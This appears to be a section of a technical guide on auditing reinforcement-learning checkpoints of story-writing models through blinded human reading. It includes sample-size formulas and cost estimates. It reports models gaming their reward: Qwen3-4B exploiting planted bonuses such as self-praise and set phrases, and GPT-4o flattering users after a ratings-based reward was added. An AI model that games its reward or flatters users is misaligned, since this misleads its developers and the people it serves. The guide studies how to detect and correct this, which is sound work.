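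The risk of copying depends on how the developer uses the human text. POLARIS trains the model directly on the words of each story. If the human story is only an opponent, or is used with a discriminator, the writing model never sees the text and receives only the result of the comparison or a probability. Both methods should cause much less copying, although Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the same Reddit stories beforehand, which reintroduces the risk.

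Rajendhran and colleagues have not released the anthology stories, and they restrict the model trained on them to academic research. Their publicly released model was trained without human references. They say they don't endorse commercial training on copyrighted books without the appropriate rights. A company that wanted to sell a model trained on human references would need the rights to them, or would have to use stories old enough to be out of copyright. A model trained on those older stories might replace its current habits with those of Victorian magazine fiction.

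## Having people read checkpoints during training

In a checkpoint audit, people read stories from saved checkpoints at set intervals during training, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which story. Developers can use the findings to decide whether to stop the run, restore an earlier checkpoint or change the reward. Using human stories in the reward teaches the model how people write, but doesn't require anyone to read the model's own stories.

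A final evaluation involves the same kind of reading but comes too late to change the run. POLARIS's two readers, for example, saw only finished models. Human preference data becomes part of the reward, as in the judge that Liao and colleagues trained, and a writing model can exploit anything such a judge has learned wrongly. *CARE* (2026), a paper on updating rubrics during training, describes continually collecting human feedback and updating the reward model as standard practice, "though costly and slow". Auditing checkpoints takes far fewer human judgments, because the readers only have to notice a problem, not teach a model to score every draft.

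### How many stories to read

If a habit appears in a share p of a checkpoint's stories, a random sample of n stories contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the sample size has to be

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

One letter from a dead relative is rarely enough for a reader to identify a habit, so the table also gives the sample size needed to find three examples.

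| Share of stories with the habit | Stories for one example | Stories for three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

These figures are correct only if readers notice every example. If they overlook half, a habit that appears in 5% of stories is as hard to find as one that appears in 2.5%, and the number of stories they need to read rises from 59 to 119.

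Few developers can pay people to read 299 stories per checkpoint, but a program can search every draft that training produces. Baldo and colleagues' LitBench run generated 512 drafts per step, so a habit found in 1% of drafts would usually appear several times per step. It therefore makes sense to use a program to find rare phrases and have people look for habits without fixed wording.

In that run, the language model that looked for bad habits read 32 drafts at a time, two from each of 16 groups, with labels showing which had a positive advantage. It concentrated on those, because training already discourages the others. A habit found in at least 9% of drafts has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 32. Human auditors could sample drafts the same way, but they should see the labels only after writing down their findings, because the labels may influence what they notice.

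### Reading in batches

Readers can't spot a tic in a single story, so each reader should compare a batch of stories from one checkpoint with a batch from an earlier checkpoint and a batch written by people. All three batches should use the same prompts, but the prompts within a batch should differ, because ten stories about lighthouse keepers will all mention lamps and storms whether or not the model has a tic.

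If a habit appears in 30% of a checkpoint's stories, a batch of ten stories has an 85% chance of containing at least two examples. If the habit appears in only 10% of stories, that chance falls to 26%, and it takes a batch of 30 to raise it to 82%.

Once readers suspect a habit, a program can count it in a much larger sample. Suppose they notice that characters often hold their breath, and the program finds this in 12% of the checkpoint's stories, 4% of the starting model's and 1% of the human stories. The model therefore overuses the detail compared with human writers, and its use tripled during training. For a habit that a program can't count, such as villains who repent too easily, someone has to label the larger sample by hand or check a language model's labels.

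If the writing model reasons before it writes, auditors should read some of that reasoning too. In the LitBench run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so this change would not have shown up in a check of the stories alone.

A judge model might detect repetition if it received more of the writing model's output. Baldo and colleagues tried something similar in counselling, giving their reward model the writing model's earlier replies in the same conversation. The benchmark score still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

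### Comparing two checkpoints

Finding a habit doesn't settle whether the stories have become worse. For that, readers have to choose between stories from the current checkpoint and an earlier one. If q is the true share of comparisons that the better checkpoint would win, the number needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real preference of this size four times out of five. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 comparisons, a 60% preference about 194, and a 70% preference 47.

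The formula treats every comparison as independent, but one reader's choices tend to resemble each other. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* accounts for this by clustering its standard errors by reader. When planning an audit, a developer can multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's choices. With 20 comparisons per reader and a correlation of only 0.05, the number of comparisons needed rises from 194 to 378. Having nineteen people read 20 pairs each is therefore much better than having two people read 97 each.

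Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. If nothing is wrong and each of ten independent audits has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of runs will have at least one. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per audit brings the share of runs with a false alarm back to about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed per audit from 194 to about 330.

Readers should say which story they prefer before they fill in any checklist of faults. The checklist could mislead them, as the shared rubric misled the judges in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

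### Whose opinion counts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared excerpts by people and models in blinded pairs, using 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The paper's odds ratios imply that when the models were only prompted to imitate an author, trained readers picked the AI excerpt for its writing quality about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%.

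The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained readers scored 0.41 on writing quality and general readers scored 0.08. Trained readers, but not general readers, tended to reject excerpts that a detector classified as AI-written, and clichés explained part of this tendency.

So experts are the better choice for finding tics. The intended audience should judge whether a tic matters, though a general reader who accepts a cliché in one 450-word excerpt may tire of it over ten stories. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also divides readers by taste. One of its two main groups is mostly lay readers, who value varied vocabulary and readable prose.

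A developer should report the preferences of experts and lay readers separately. If 70% of experts prefer the earlier checkpoint and 70% of lay readers prefer the later one, combining equal numbers of each produces a tie, which looks as though training had changed nothing.

### When exploits appear

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives some of the best evidence on how often people need to read checkpoints, although its tasks are health questions and general instructions, not fiction. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and another added half a point if the response contained a planted feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

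They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which two measures had both crossed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start (step) | Range across thresholds |
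|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Set phrase ("feel free") | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Set word ("empower") | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

An auditor who stopped reading at step 400 would have missed self-praise in both tasks. Features that often appeared in good responses early in training tended to be exploited sooner. This complicates an audit, because readers may not object to a habit they see mostly in good stories.

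Some exploits spread very quickly. The phrase "feel free" appeared in 20% of high-scoring health responses at step 93 and 60% at step 111, so an audit every 50 steps could miss most of the rise. The three-part format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Auditors can use exposure measured before training to decide which habits to look for first, but they still need to keep reading until training ends.

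Five of the researchers also labelled 120 responses from before, around and after the start of exploitation in four of the runs, without knowing the training step or the reward. All five chose the same label (absent, weak or dominant) for 85 of the responses, and only one response got both "absent" and "dominant". But they had been given a definition of the planted feature, so the result is good evidence that people can recognise a habit once someone has named it, but little evidence of whether they would have discovered it themselves.

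### Cheaper readers

The same team built a language-model agent to find the starting points from training logs, without telling it which feature the judge rewarded. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed at an exploit, counted how often it appeared at several steps, and looked more closely where the count rose. With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, it detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimated starting points fell within the range across thresholds in four runs and missed it by five and six steps in the other two. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

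The researchers recommend the agent's method to human auditors as well. In an exploratory run, an agent using a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It noticed the overuse of "empower" but estimated that it began at step 631 instead of step 116. A developer who relied on that estimate would have restored a checkpoint that already overused the word.

The better agent cost about five cents per run. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 26 hours to read 194 pairs of 1,000-word stories. At an assumed $40 an hour, one such comparison costs about $1,000, while the entire POLARIS training run cost less than $500. Reading 59 stories takes about four hours and costs about $160, so a developer could do this regularly and save the full comparisons for deciding whether to stop training or restore an earlier checkpoint.

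An automatic check can also signal when people should read more. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from a different model family every 20 training steps, and tracking the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A sudden rise in that share would be a good reason for an extra audit.

The agent was less reliable at explaining exploits than at dating them. In the health run with friendly closings, its diagnosis was padding with self-commentary, while a version using another model gave verbosity as the cause. A penalty based on either diagnosis could have missed the real exploit, so a person should check the examples before the developer changes the reward.

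### Warnings that did not stop a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen when readers cannot stop a release. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

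Before OpenAI launched the update, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, began to withdraw it three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

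This case involved chat, not fiction, and the testers were examining a finished candidate rather than a checkpoint during training. It is also a single case, chosen because it went wrong. The account doesn't include how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell from it how much weight a vague complaint deserves. The human trial users liked the flattering version, so asking readers which version they prefer is not enough. Auditors should also describe what has changed.

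OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. Before an audit, the developer should decide what will stop the run. One possible rule is to stop if two readers independently name the same habit and a count confirms that it has at least doubled since the start of training.

### Tracing a habit to its reward

In the goblin case, people noticed the habit months before OpenAI found its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the investigation include them. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

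The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where the goblins appeared. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Staff then compared training outputs with and without the creature words, which led them to that personality's reward. An audit of fiction could similarly count how often a habit appears, find the prompts where it is most common, and compare the judge's scores for otherwise similar drafts with and without it.

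The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, so a developer who trains a model on horror and romance should check its crime stories and comedies as well.

Restoring an old checkpoint might not have removed the goblins permanently, because many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes a tic more common, the model's outputs become training examples, and those examples make the tic more common again. When auditors find a tic, the developer therefore needs to search any saved outputs that might enter a later model's training data.

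The stopgap instruction in Codex was much broader than the habit it was meant to suppress. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the instruction covered all "other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI's investigation had found that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### After the audit

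An audit can find a habit only after it has formed, and it doesn't correct the habit. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes some or all of the habit, but the judge still overrates it. In the earlier example, held breaths took over after about 90 steps from a starting rate of 5%. If the restored checkpoint has them in 10% of its stories, they would take over again after about 45 steps of training with the same judge.

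The developer therefore has to change the reward as well, using one of the remedies from the earlier sections. *CARE* distinguishes flawed rubric criteria, which the developer should rewrite, from habits that no criterion covers, which call for a new criterion. Either change can lead the model to a different exploit, so the next audit has to look for new habits as well as the old one.

Choosing checkpoints by readers' votes is also a weak form of optimisation. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and readers compare each with the starting model 194 times. On average, the winner will look about 5.5 percentage points better than it is, by chance alone. Testing it with new readers and new prompts can correct that estimate.

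New readers who share the previous group's tastes won't correct its biases. If the first group likes ornate endings, the second probably will too, and their choices will repeatedly favour checkpoints that write them. This selection pressure is far weaker than the training judge's, because readers choose among ten checkpoints while the judge scores thousands of drafts. It grows if the developer rewrites the reward after every audit to suit the same readers. The developer can limit the problem by changing some of the readers for each audit and reserving others for the final evaluation.

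### Do audits improve the stories?

No published study seems to compare fiction runs with and without human audits. The closest is the pair of LitBench runs by Baldo and colleagues, in which a language model did the auditing and its findings became penalties. These are the scores on the creative writing benchmark:

| Run | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 58.9 | 54.8 |
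| Audit and penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Restoring the best checkpoint of the unaudited run would have raised its final score by 4.1 points, more than two thirds of the 5.7-point gap between the two final models. Much of the benefit of an audit might therefore come from knowing when to stop training. This estimate is generous, because it assumes the auditor picks the best checkpoint perfectly, and the benchmark's judge also wrote the penalties.

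A proper test would need at least three kinds of run from the same starting model: one without audits, one in which readers can only stop training or restore a checkpoint, and one in which they can also change the reward. Each kind would need to be repeated several times, since a single run can go well or badly by chance. Readers who took no part in the audits would compare batches of stories from the final models, and a full phrase count would check for new tics.
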